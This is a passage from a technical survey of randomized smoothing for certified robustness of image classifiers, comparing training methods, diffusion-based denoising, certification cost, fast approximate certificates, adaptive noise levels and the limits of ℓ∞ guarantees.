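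MACER, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a network to maximise the certified radius directly. Vote counts change in whole steps and so have no usable gradient. MACER therefore replaces each vote with the network's class probabilities and puts their average into the radius formula. Jeong and Shin object that this undervalues some good networks. Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives the right one a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy. The right class wins every vote, so with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies CERTIFY returns the maximum radius of 1.91. MACER's approximation gives 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.6) = 0.13, so training pushes the network's confidence up even though its certified radius is already at the maximum.

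SmoothAdv, proposed by Salman and colleagues in 2019, adds adversarial training to randomized smoothing. For each training picture, PGD searches within an ℓ2 limit for the change δ that most raises the loss of the averaged prediction, again averaging probabilities instead of votes. One configuration that Jeong and Shin tested takes ten steps within a radius of 1.0 and averages over eight noisy copies. The trainer then adds noise to the attacked picture and trains the base classifier to label it correctly. A weak attack during training is less of a problem here than in ordinary adversarial training. It may leave the votes more divided, but gradient masking cannot inflate the result because CERTIFY counts those votes after training.

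Jeong and Shin compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network and σ = 0.5. They ran each method with its own published code and reported training times for a single GPU.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Average radius | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 0.525 | 4.6 |
| Consistency (λ = 20) | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 0.737 | 8.7 |
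| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 0.691 | 14.1 |
| SmoothAdv (best settings) | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 0.717 | 23.1 |

All three refinements certify far more images than plain noise training at radius 1.0 and above. They all lose some clean accuracy, MACER the least and SmoothAdv the most. SmoothAdv certifies the most images at radius 1.5, but it took five times as long to train as the plain method, and its settings came from a search over hundreds of models. On a 20-layer network, the settings tuned for 110 layers did slightly worse than the default ones. Consistency regularization gets most of the benefit without using adversarial attacks during training.

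Smoothing replaces adversarial training as the source of the guarantee, but adversarial training is still a good way to get larger certified radii. In Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 experiments at σ = 1.0, combining SmoothAdv with consistency regularization gave the best average radius, 0.799. More recently, *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* found that adversarial training raised the certified accuracy of a PixelDP-style defence on CIFAR-10 by 8.3 points at radius 0.05 and 10.7 points at radius 0.10.

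### Putting a denoiser in front

All of these methods require training a classifier for noise, usually once for each σ. That is a serious obstacle for someone who has a large pre-trained classifier, or can only send it queries. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the classifier alone and defines the base classifier as

$$f(x+\eta)=f_{\text{clf}}\big(D(x+\eta)\big),$$

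where $D$ is a denoiser and $f_{\text{clf}}$ an ordinary classifier. The certificate is valid however badly the denoiser works. A bad denoiser only makes the radius smaller or the label wrong.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes the two losses used to train such denoisers. Mean squared error compares the denoised image with the original pixel by pixel. The stability loss compares the classifier's predictions on the two images, and it gave Salman and colleagues better results. This makes sense because a denoising error, whatever its size, affects the vote only if it changes the predicted label.

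Denoised smoothing was more convenient than plain noise training but certified fewer ImageNet pictures: 33% compared with 49% at radius 0.5, and 14% compared with 37% at radius 1.0. The denoisers of 2020 left pictures too damaged for a classifier trained on clean ones.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Diffusion models already contain a strong denoiser. To train one, people take a clean picture $x$, pick a timestep $t$ and compute

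$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ comes from a fixed schedule and is unrelated to CERTIFY's failure probability α. It falls from near 1 at the first timestep, when the image is almost clean, to near 0 at the last, when it is almost all noise. The model learns to recover $x$ from $x_t$, in practice by predicting the noise ξ.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put such a model in front of an ordinary classifier and trained neither. The only technical problem is that smoothing and diffusion add noise differently. Smoothing leaves the picture at full strength and produces $x+\eta$, where η has variance σ². The diffusion model expects a picture shrunk by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ with noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$. Multiplying the smoothed copy by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ shrinks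 the picture correctly and leaves noise of variance $\alpha_t\sigma^2$. The two match when

$$\alpha_t\sigma^2=1-\alpha_t,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Certified radii normally refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, but these diffusion models take values between −1 and 1, which doubles every distance. Noise with σ = 0.25 on the first scale therefore becomes σ = 0.5 on the second, so $\alpha_t = 1/(1+0.5^2) = 0.8$. Multiplying the noisy image by √0.8 ≈ 0.894 then reduces the noise level from 0.5 to about 0.447, which matches the model's noise level of $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t} = \sqrt{0.2}$. The other usual levels on the first scale, σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, give $\alpha_t$ = 0.5 and 0.2. A radius computed on the wider scale must be halved to convert it back to the 0 to 1 scale.

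Each vote then takes four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with the chosen σ to the picture.
2. Multiply the result by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, where $t$ is the timestep that matches σ.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean picture.
4. Classify that estimate.

CERTIFY repeats this thousands of times and counts the labels as before. The schedule is fixed, so each σ requires finding the matching timestep only once.

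A diffusion model is better at removing noise before classification than a denoiser built for the purpose, and Carlini and colleagues traced the advantage to the range of noise levels in its training. They trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and measured how accurately an unmodified classifier labelled the denoised images. On images with noise at σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1% with one trained on three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

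### Why one denoising step beat many

Diffusion models normally generate pictures over hundreds of steps. At each step, the model estimates the clean picture, then mixes that estimate with the current picture and some fresh noise to get a slightly less noisy picture. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate.

That first estimate is close to an average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the noisy one, so it is blurry but mostly faithful. The full process instead produces one sharp possibility, filling in details that the noise destroyed. Carlini and colleagues show examples at σ = 1.0 where the result looks realistic but shows something different from the original. They attribute this to the fresh noise added in each round, which can only destroy information about the original, since the noisy picture already contains all that is available. A single step also takes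 far less computation, which matters when one certificate requires at least 10,000 noisy copies.

The fresh noise seems to matter more than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise between steps and runs the diffusion model 35 times per picture. At σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 pictures from 35.8% to 53.8% for a Wide-ResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% for a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. They did not report certificates for this version, which would need 35 times as much computation for denoising.

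DensePure, another diffusion-based method, keeps the random steps but denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote among the results. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, tested it on ImageNet at radius 0.5. It certified 57.0% of pictures with one denoised version per copy and 64.6% with five, compared with 61.0% for one-step denoising. Certifying a picture took 52 minutes with five versions and under four minutes with one-step denoising. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that voting within each copy raises certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, because the votes strengthen the right label's lead on easy pictures but can strengthen a wrong label on hard ones.

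### The results of 2022

The tables below come from Carlini and colleagues, who took the figures for other methods from the original papers. Each entry is the certified accuracy at the best σ for that radius, with the same classifier's clean accuracy in brackets. DRT is an ensemble of specially trained networks.

| ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
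| Noise training | 49.0% (67.0%) | 37.0% (57.0%) | 29.0% (57.0%) | 19.0% (44.0%) | 12.0% (44.0%) |
| Consistency | 50.0% (55.0%) | 44.0% (55.0%) | 34.0% (55.0%) | 24.0% (41.0%) | 17.0% (41.0%) |
| MACER | 57.0% (68.0%) | 43.0% (64.0%) | 31.0% (64.0%) | 25.0% (48.0%) | 14.0% (48.0%) |
| SmoothAdv | 56.0% (65.0%) | 43.0% (54.0%) | 37.0% (54.0%) | 27.0% (40.0%) | 20.0% (40.0%) |
| DRT ensemble | 46.8% (52.2%) | 44.4% (55.2%) | 39.8% (49.8%) | 30.4% (49.8%) | 23.4% (49.8%) |
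| Custom denoiser | 33.0% (60.0%) | 14.0% (38.0%) | 6.0% (38.0%) | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

At radius 0.5, the diffusion denoiser certified 71.1% of images, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method, and had higher clean accuracy. Its advantage shrinks as the radius grows. The ensemble is slightly ahead at radii 1.5 and 2.0 in Carlini and colleagues' own table, although they claim the best results up to radius 2. At radius 3.0, the diffusion denoiser certified only 13.1%, well below SmoothAdv and the ensemble, even though its clean accuracy at that noise level was 10 to 20 points higher than theirs.

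Carlini and colleagues suggest that under very heavy noise the diffusion model adds features of the wrong class. Even a few such errors can prevent certification at a large radius. With their 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet picture, σ = 1.0 and a failure probability of 0.001, a radius of 3.0 requires at least 9,997 votes for the same label. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, about 99.9% agreement would be enough. Some of the shortfall at radius 3.0 may therefore come from the smaller sample.

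CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern at smaller radii.

| CIFAR-10 | Extra data | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | no | 61.0% (75.0%) | 43.0% (75.0%) | 22.0% (66.0%) |
| Consistency | no | 68.8% (77.8%) | 58.1% (75.8%) | 37.8% (52.3%) |
| MACER | no | 71.0% (81.0%) | 59.0% (81.0%) | 38.0% (66.0%) |
| SmoothAdv | no | 67.4% (75.6%) | 57.6% (75.6%) | 38.3% (57.4%) |
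| SmoothAdv | yes | 74.9% (84.3%) | 63.4% (80.1%) | 39.6% (62.2%) |
| Custom denoiser | no | 56.0% (72.0%) | 41.0% (62.0%) | 19.0% (44.0%) |
| Diffusion, Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6% (83.8%) | 55.7% (83.8%) | 26.1% (65.8%) |
| Diffusion, fine-tuned Wide-ResNet | no | 76.7% (85.9%) | 63.8% (85.9%) | 36.4% (74.5%) |
| Diffusion, vision transformer | yes | 76.7% (88.1%) | 63.0% (88.1%) | 32.1% (77.0%) |
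| Diffusion, fine-tuned transformer | yes | 79.3% (91.2%) | 65.5% (91.2%) | 35.5% (81.5%) |

### How much the classifier contributes

The 2022 comparison is uneven. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier that was trained on extra data and reached 88.6% accuracy on clean images. Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters.

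The CIFAR-10 table separates some of these effects. With a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, the diffusion denoiser reached 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. This was about seven points lower than with the vision transformer and slightly lower than consistency regularization, MACER or SmoothAdv without extra data. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images raised the figure to 63.8%, above all three of those methods. Extra data is therefore not essential, but without it the classifier needs some fine-tuning.

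The Wide-ResNet is still much larger than the 110-layer network used for most of the older results. Hedayatnia and colleagues placed that older network after the diffusion denoiser. Without fine-tuning, its certified accuracy was 61.4%, 45.2% and 23.0% at the three radii, almost the same as with plain noise training. With fine-tuning, it was 57.0% at radius 0.5, about the same as the better training methods, and 42.8% at radius 1.0, higher than theirs.

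The results on ImageNet are similar. Lei and colleagues repeated the diffusion method with a smaller classifier that was 81.35% accurate on clean images. Certified accuracy fell from 71.1% to 61.0% at radius 0.5 and from 54.3% to 41.4% at radius 1.0, which is no better than consistency regularization or SmoothAdv on a ResNet-50. So most of the 2022 gain probably came from the classifier. The gain is still useful, because the method is meant to let anyone plug in the best classifier available, but it is weak evidence that denoising is better than training on noise.

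A fairer test is to teach a large pre-trained classifier to handle noise directly. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) froze a vision transformer and trained a small set of added weights, only 81,000 in one version, on noisy pictures. On ImageNet this did almost as well as the diffusion denoiser. The paper's headline figure of 98% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not comparable with the figures above, because the paper lists its own results by noise level and other methods' results by radius. The 98.2% is also higher than the 97.0% clean accuracy given with it, although a classifier's certified accuracy cannot exceed its own accuracy on the same pictures.

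### Fine-tuned classifiers and one-pass models

Hedayatnia and colleagues tried to repair the weakness at large radii. If the diffusion model predicts the noise as $\hat\xi$, its one-step estimate of the picture is

$$\hat x=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\xi}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}=x+\sigma(\xi-\hat\xi).$$

The error in the denoised image is σ times the error in the predicted noise, so the same prediction error produces an image error four times as large at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25. Fine-tuning the classifier on randomly noised and then denoised images gets it used to typical errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues apply adversarial training to the smoothing noise to find more harmful errors. They draw noise, take a gradient step on it that increases the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and train the classifier on the result.

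On ImageNet, an 87-million-parameter classifier reached a certified accuracy at radius 0.5 of 62% without fine-tuning, 68% with ordinary fine-tuning and 74% with the proposed method. At radius 3.0 it reached 13%, 22% and 29%, so the weakness at large radii seems fixable. However, the test used only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of about three to five percentage points.

Lei and colleagues dropped the denoiser. Their model, rRCM, first learns from unlabelled pictures. It receives two copies of a picture with the same noise pattern at slightly different strengths, and learns to give them matching internal representations that differ from those of other pictures. Linking neighbouring noise levels gradually ties very noisy pictures to clean ones. Lei and colleagues then fine-tune the model on labelled noisy pictures for each σ, with a form of consistency regularization. The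 result is an ordinary noise-trained classifier with better pretraining, and each vote takes one pass through one network.

With 10,000 noisy copies, rRCM certified an ImageNet picture in 6 seconds, while the diffusion denoiser took almost four minutes. rRCM certified 62.6% of pictures at radius 0.5 and 27.0% at radius 2.0, compared with 61.0% and 21.2% for the diffusion denoiser with a classifier of the same size. A deeper version of rRCM reached 64.0% and 32.6%. Lei and colleagues report that rRCM beats diffusion-based methods at every radius, but in their tests DensePure with five votes was slightly ahead at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues' original system, which uses a much larger classifier, is also ahead at radii 0.5 and 1.0 but falls behind from 1.5 onwards.

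Off-the-shelf diffusion denoising is still a common starting point. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses it for both parts of a system that chooses σ separately for each image. Speed is now a main goal of competing methods. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports certified accuracy competitive with diffusion pipelines at 9 to 12 times their speed.

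## What a smoothing certificate costs and where it stops

CERTIFY runs the base classifier once for every noisy copy it draws. With 100,000 copies per picture on one graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours.

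Certification is still slow on newer hardware because the networks have grown too. The diffusion denoiser and vision transformer that Carlini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 process 825 images a second on an A100, a much faster card. At that rate, a certificate from 100,000 noisy copies of an image takes 121 seconds, about eight times as long as in 2019. Certifying all 10,000 test images would take one A100 two weeks.

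### Certifying and predicting

Predicting a label without certifying it takes much less computation. PREDICT only has to establish which label leads, and on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 Cohen and colleagues ran it with 100 copies in 0.15 seconds per picture. The main drawback of using fewer copies is that PREDICT abstains more often. With a failure probability of 0.001, it abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy with 100 copies was still 65%, only two points below the 67% that the same classifier reached with 100,000, so most of the abstentions must fall on pictures that it would have labelled wrongly anyway.

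The number of copies cannot go much lower, because PREDICT needs at least eleven to return any label at this failure probability. If the votes were fair coin flips, ten would all agree with probability 0.002, which is too high.

A developer can certify a test set once to estimate how robust the classifier is, and then deploy it with PREDICT. Users get quick answers, but PREDICT doesn't give them the certified radius for a new picture. A system that has to act on the radius, for example by sending doubtful pictures to a person, must run the full certification on each one.

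### How an attacker can force an abstention

An example shows how easily an attacker inside the certified radius can make PREDICT abstain. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and the top label has 97.7% of the votes, which gives a certified radius of 1.0. A change of length 0.95 can lower that share to

$$\Phi\Big(2-\frac{0.95}{0.5}\Big)=\Phi(0.1)=0.54.$$

The label still has a majority, so the certificate holds. But with 100 copies, PREDICT abstains unless one label gets at least 67 votes, and a label with a 54% share gets that many less than 1% of the time. The attacker therefore turns a correct answer into an abstention on almost every attempt. With 10,000 copies, a label needs only about 5,165 votes, so the same attack almost always fails.

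Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top label keeps a lead large enough for PREDICT to detect. In the example, a label needs a share of about 77% to win 67 of 100 votes at least 99% of the time. Since Φ⁻¹(0.77) = 0.74, the radius that guarantees an answer is 0.5 × (2 − 0.74) = 0.63 instead of 1.0. If a person checks the picture after an abstention, the attacker has only wasted that person's time, but a vehicle that has to either brake or keep going can't abstain safely.

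### Stopping early

The safest way to save computation is to stop sampling once the votes are decisive, which Voráček's confidence sequences allow without weakening the guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that his method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, versus 9.8 for ordinary sampling, and 25 seconds per ImageNet image, versus 124. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 hardly changed (40.9% and 41.4% on CIFAR-10, 45.6% and 45.4% on ImageNet).

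Stopping early saves fewer copies for a user who wants nearly the largest radius that the votes allow. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that stops when further sampling would probably enlarge the radius by less than 1%. On CIFAR-10, it used an average of 7,281 of a possible 10,000 copies. Their version also computes an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound after stopping, which invalidates the stated failure probability, as Voráček warned.

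Three proposals from 2026 go further and remove most or all of the noisy copies. Each replaces the votes with an assumption or a weaker guarantee.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces the noisy copies of the picture with a formula. It runs the network once on the clean picture and computes how the last hidden layer responds to small changes in the pixels. It then treats the network as linear around that picture, so Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores. It approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. The method draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, counts how often each class has the highest probability, and puts the share into the usual radius formula.

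Sampling from a Dirichlet distribution takes almost no computation. The reported time falls to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. It falls from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds for one compact network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer.

The saving depends on the linear approximation, which is accurate for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 28. The paper proves an error bound only for the step from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution, and only if the scores vary little under noise. The bound doesn't cover how far the real network departs from the linear one, and the radius doesn't account for either error. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the Dirichlet distribution more precise, but that distribution may still be wrong.

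The paper's own results suggest that the approximation is often wrong. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and networks trained without noise, direct sampling certified the right label on 8.4% of pictures, while the Laplace-bridged method certified it on 85.4%. At radius 0.5, the figures were 0.8% and 81.1%. The theorem requires the right label to win at least 84.1% of the real votes at that radius, and 100,000 real votes would have revealed such a majority. Most of the Laplace-bridged certificates therefore cannot be true of the smoothed classifier. The gap is better evidence that the approximation fails than of the improvement in robustness that the paper claims.

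### A network that predicts the votes

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the votes. They run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training picture and store the share of votes for each label. The surrogate, a copy of the base classifier with a retrained final layer, learns to predict these shares from the clean picture. Unlike the Laplace-bridged method, it then checks its predictions against real votes:

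1. Take a set of calibration pictures that the surrogate has not seen.
2. For each one, calculate how far the surrogate's top share exceeds a lower bound obtained by real sampling.
3. Choose an offset that covers this excess for a set fraction of the calibration pictures.
4. Subtract the offset from every later prediction before calculating the radius.

A new picture then takes one pass through the surrogate. RRISE certified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius just above zero, compared with 70.9% for sampling. But it needs about 500 million passes for CIFAR-10 before it produces the first certificate. Its total computation falls below that of fixed sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 pictures, depending on the dataset, and below that of the two early-stopping or budgeting methods in the comparison after 165,000 to 425,000.

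RRISE's guarantee is much weaker than CERTIFY's. In the main experiments, its lower bound may fail with probability 25%, while Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. Park and colleagues gave the sampling methods the same 25% to make the comparison fair. CERTIFY's 0.1% also applies to each picture separately and comes from the noise in that run, whereas RRISE's 25% is an average over pictures. The surrogate may overestimate the votes on up to a quarter of them, and running it again on such a picture gives the same overestimate. Sampling can easily lower its failure probability, but the surrogate can't. With the 1,000 calibration pictures Park and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a total failure probability of 0.1% would require an offset as large as the worst overestimate in the whole set.

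The calibration assumes that new pictures come from the same distribution as the calibration pictures, but an attacker's pictures do not. The surrogate is an ordinary network that receives the picture without added noise, so an attacker can search for a change that makes it confidently wrong. Within the certified radius of a clean picture, the smoothed classifier's answer will not change, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's answer, which may change.

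### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) also accept an average guarantee in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, but theirs covers attacked pictures. They still take the label from the smoothed classifier, using 50 noisy copies, but replace the certificate with a test that needs only one more run of the network. They add noise to the picture once more, run the network on it, and approve the label if its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run both the test and the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled pictures. A false approval can only happen on a picture that the full certificate rejects, so they choose the lowest threshold at which the test rarely approves such pictures.

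The test has to stay reliable when an attacker has altered the picture. Because it uses a noisy copy, the probability of approval obeys the same limit as a vote share: a change of length $r$ can raise it from $p$ to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma)$. To keep false approvals under 5% after an attack, the threshold must therefore keep them under

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

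on clean pictures. The table shows this limit for σ = 0.5, along with the results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

| Radius | Limit on clean pictures | Full certificate, correct and certified | Proxy, correct and approved | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 41.1% | none | none |

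The last row is empty because the calibration set is too small. The method counts one extra false approval as a precaution, so with 500 pictures the estimated rate can't go below 1/501, or 0.2%. A version that uses 5,000 or more noisy copies of each calibration picture reaches radius 0.75 with a diffusion denoiser and a large transformer.

At radius 0.14, the proxy takes 51 passes per picture, while the full procedure takes 2,000. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested running the proxy first and using the full procedure only on pictures the proxy rejects. This takes 829 passes per picture on average and certifies 72.4% of pictures, compared with 70.1% for the full procedure alone. The combined method can certify more pictures only because its guarantee is weaker.

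The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all pictures, not just the approved ones. At radius 0.5 the proxy approves 29% of pictures, so the guarantee would still hold if one approval in six were false. The measured rate, which counts an approval as false if the full certificate rejects the picture, was 0.3% of all pictures, or about one approval in a hundred. The rate also stayed below 5% in a separate test with an attack designed to break randomized smoothing. But these rates are averages. The rate varies between classes, and an attacker who can choose which pictures to submit can concentrate on the weakest classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing large datasets, where a few errors are tolerable.

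### One σ for every picture

Even with unlimited computation, a smoothed classifier must use a single noise level σ, and no σ was best at every radius in the 2019 ImageNet results. Published comparisons usually report the result from the best σ at each radius, so one row of a table can combine results from three different classifiers, while anyone who deploys one of them gets only that classifier's results.

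One remedy is to choose σ separately for each image, with less noise for fragile images and more for robust ones. Ideally, one system would then do at least as well at every radius as the best classifier with a fixed σ. But the certificate's proof assumes the same σ for the original and altered images, so it no longer holds if the attacker's change also alters the choice of σ.

In high dimensions, a small difference in σ between nearby inputs is enough to break the certificate. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length within 1.5 of 27.7, while noise with σ = 0.55 has a length of about 30.5. A base classifier could return "cat" at every point within 29.1 of the original picture and "dog" everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, almost every vote is for "cat", and CERTIFY returns a radius above 1.8. If a tiny change to the picture changes the chosen σ to 0.55, almost every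 vote is for "dog". Real networks don't behave like this, but the certificate is supposed to hold for any base classifier. At ImageNet resolution, a 1% difference in σ would be enough.

Dual Randomized Smoothing, by Sun and colleagues, keeps the certificate valid by also smoothing the choice of σ. One smoothed classifier chooses σ by vote, and that choice has its own certified radius. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using that σ. Within the smaller of the two radii, the choice of σ cannot change and the usual theorem applies. If the choice is certified to 0.8 and the label to 1.15, the combined certificate is 0.8. Each vote can have a failure probability of 0.0005, for a total of 0.001.

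This moves part of the problem to the selector, which needs a fixed noise level. Unanimous votes from 100,000 copies certify at most 3.81σ, so for a combined radius of 3.0 the selector must work with noise of at least σ = 0.79. It has to use very noisy copies of a picture to judge how much noise the picture can tolerate. The system also needs two sets of votes, which adds computation to every certificate.

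*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) instead lets a first noisy look at the picture determine how to take the second. The noise in the first look limits how much an attacker can influence that decision, and a rule from differential privacy adds up the attacker's influence over both looks. Looks with noise σ₁ and σ₂ together give the same protection as a single look with noise σ, where

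$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

Two looks at σ = 0.71 therefore protect only as well as one look at σ = 0.5. Two looks do better than one only if the first makes the second easier, for example by finding the part of the picture that matters and masking the rest. If the first look uses σ₁ = 1.0, the second needs σ₂ = 0.58 to match the protection of a single look at σ = 0.5. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixel values, an attack that changes every value by the same amount loses half its ℓ2 length, so σ₂ = 0.29 is enough. This gain applies only to ℓ∞ attacks, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into the part that the mask keeps.

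### From one norm to another

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 radii, but most results on adversarial training use ℓ∞ limits. For a picture with $d$ pixel values, the conversion is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

An attacker who can change each of an input's d values by up to ε can produce a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

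| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values $d$ | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| ℓ2 length of a full 4/255 change | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| ℓ2 length of a full 8/255 change | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| ℓ∞ guarantee from an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| ℓ∞ guarantee from an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 | 13.8/255 | 2.0/255 |

On CIFAR-10, a certificate for the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Smoothing can certify some images at that radius, but not many. With σ = 0.5, the best of the training methods that Jeong and Shin compared certified 29.1% of images at radius 1.5, and the share would be lower at 1.74. The more common radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ change of just over 2/255.

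On ImageNet, smoothing guarantees very little against ℓ∞ changes. The best diffusion pipelines certify about 70% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, which doesn't cover a change of one brightness level to every pixel value. A common ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet is 4/255, which requires a radius of 6.1. With σ = 1.0 and 100,000 noisy copies, no picture can be certified beyond 3.81, so these classifiers have no guarantee at that limit. They may still resist many ℓ∞ attacks in practice, since the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ assumes the worst direction, but the certificate can't prove that they do.

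### Why changing the noise does not help for ℓ∞

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give equally natural guarantees for other norms. For norms above ℓ2, several results in 2020 largely ruled this out. These are the ℓp norms with $p>2$,

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which give more weight to the largest individual changes as $p$ grows and approach the ℓ∞ norm.

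Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, asked how large the noise must be if it is to protect every possible base classifier against all changes of ℓp length ε. For a given gap between the two leading labels, they proved that the variance of the noise in 99% of the pixel values must grow at least in proportion to

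$$\varepsilon^2\,d^{\,1-2/p}.$$

For $p=2$ the exponent is zero, so the dimension drops out, as in the formula of Cohen and colleagues. For ℓ∞ the variance grows like ε²d, so the standard deviation grows like ε√d.

Gaussian noise with the conversion above already has this growth rate. Setting R = ε√d in the two-class formula gives

$$\sigma=\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}.$$

If 99% of the votes agree, an ℓ∞ guarantee at 8/255 requires noise with σ = 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 5.2 on ImageNet. The ImageNet value is more than five times the difference between a black pixel and a white one. A better noise distribution could improve the constant, but the required noise would still grow with √d.

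Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) used the geometry of the norms to reach the same scaling in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They showed that vote shares alone cannot give useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii much above 1/√d. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved a similar limit for noise drawn independently for each pixel value.

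These limits apply to a kind of proof, so a smoothed classifier may still be robust where no such proof is possible. Like the theorem for Gaussian noise, they assume nothing is known about the base classifier except its votes. They don't apply to a certificate that uses more information, such as a Lipschitz bound on the network. They also establish how much noise is necessary, but not how much can be added before an image becomes too hard to classify.

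Classifiers can often tolerate more noise on larger pictures. If a 56 × 56 picture is enlarged to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel in a 4 × 4 block, a classifier can average each block, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. It can then handle noise at σ = 2.0 as well as it could handle σ = 0.5 on the small picture. The ℓ2 radius and √d both grow fourfold, so the ℓ∞ radius is unchanged. Cohen and colleagues make a version of this argument to defend ℓ2 certificates at high resolution. The impossibility results therefore do not imply that ℓ∞ guarantees must shrink as resolution rises. But averaging destroys the fine detail in photographs, and higher resolution alone does not raise the ℓ∞ guarantee above the low level it had on the small picture.

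### Noise for other threats

The ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, has no such barrier, and the choice of noise matters. An ℓ2 certificate also holds for ℓ1 at the same radius, because the ℓ2 length of a change is never more than its ℓ1 length. Two other noise distributions have simple ℓ1 certificates.

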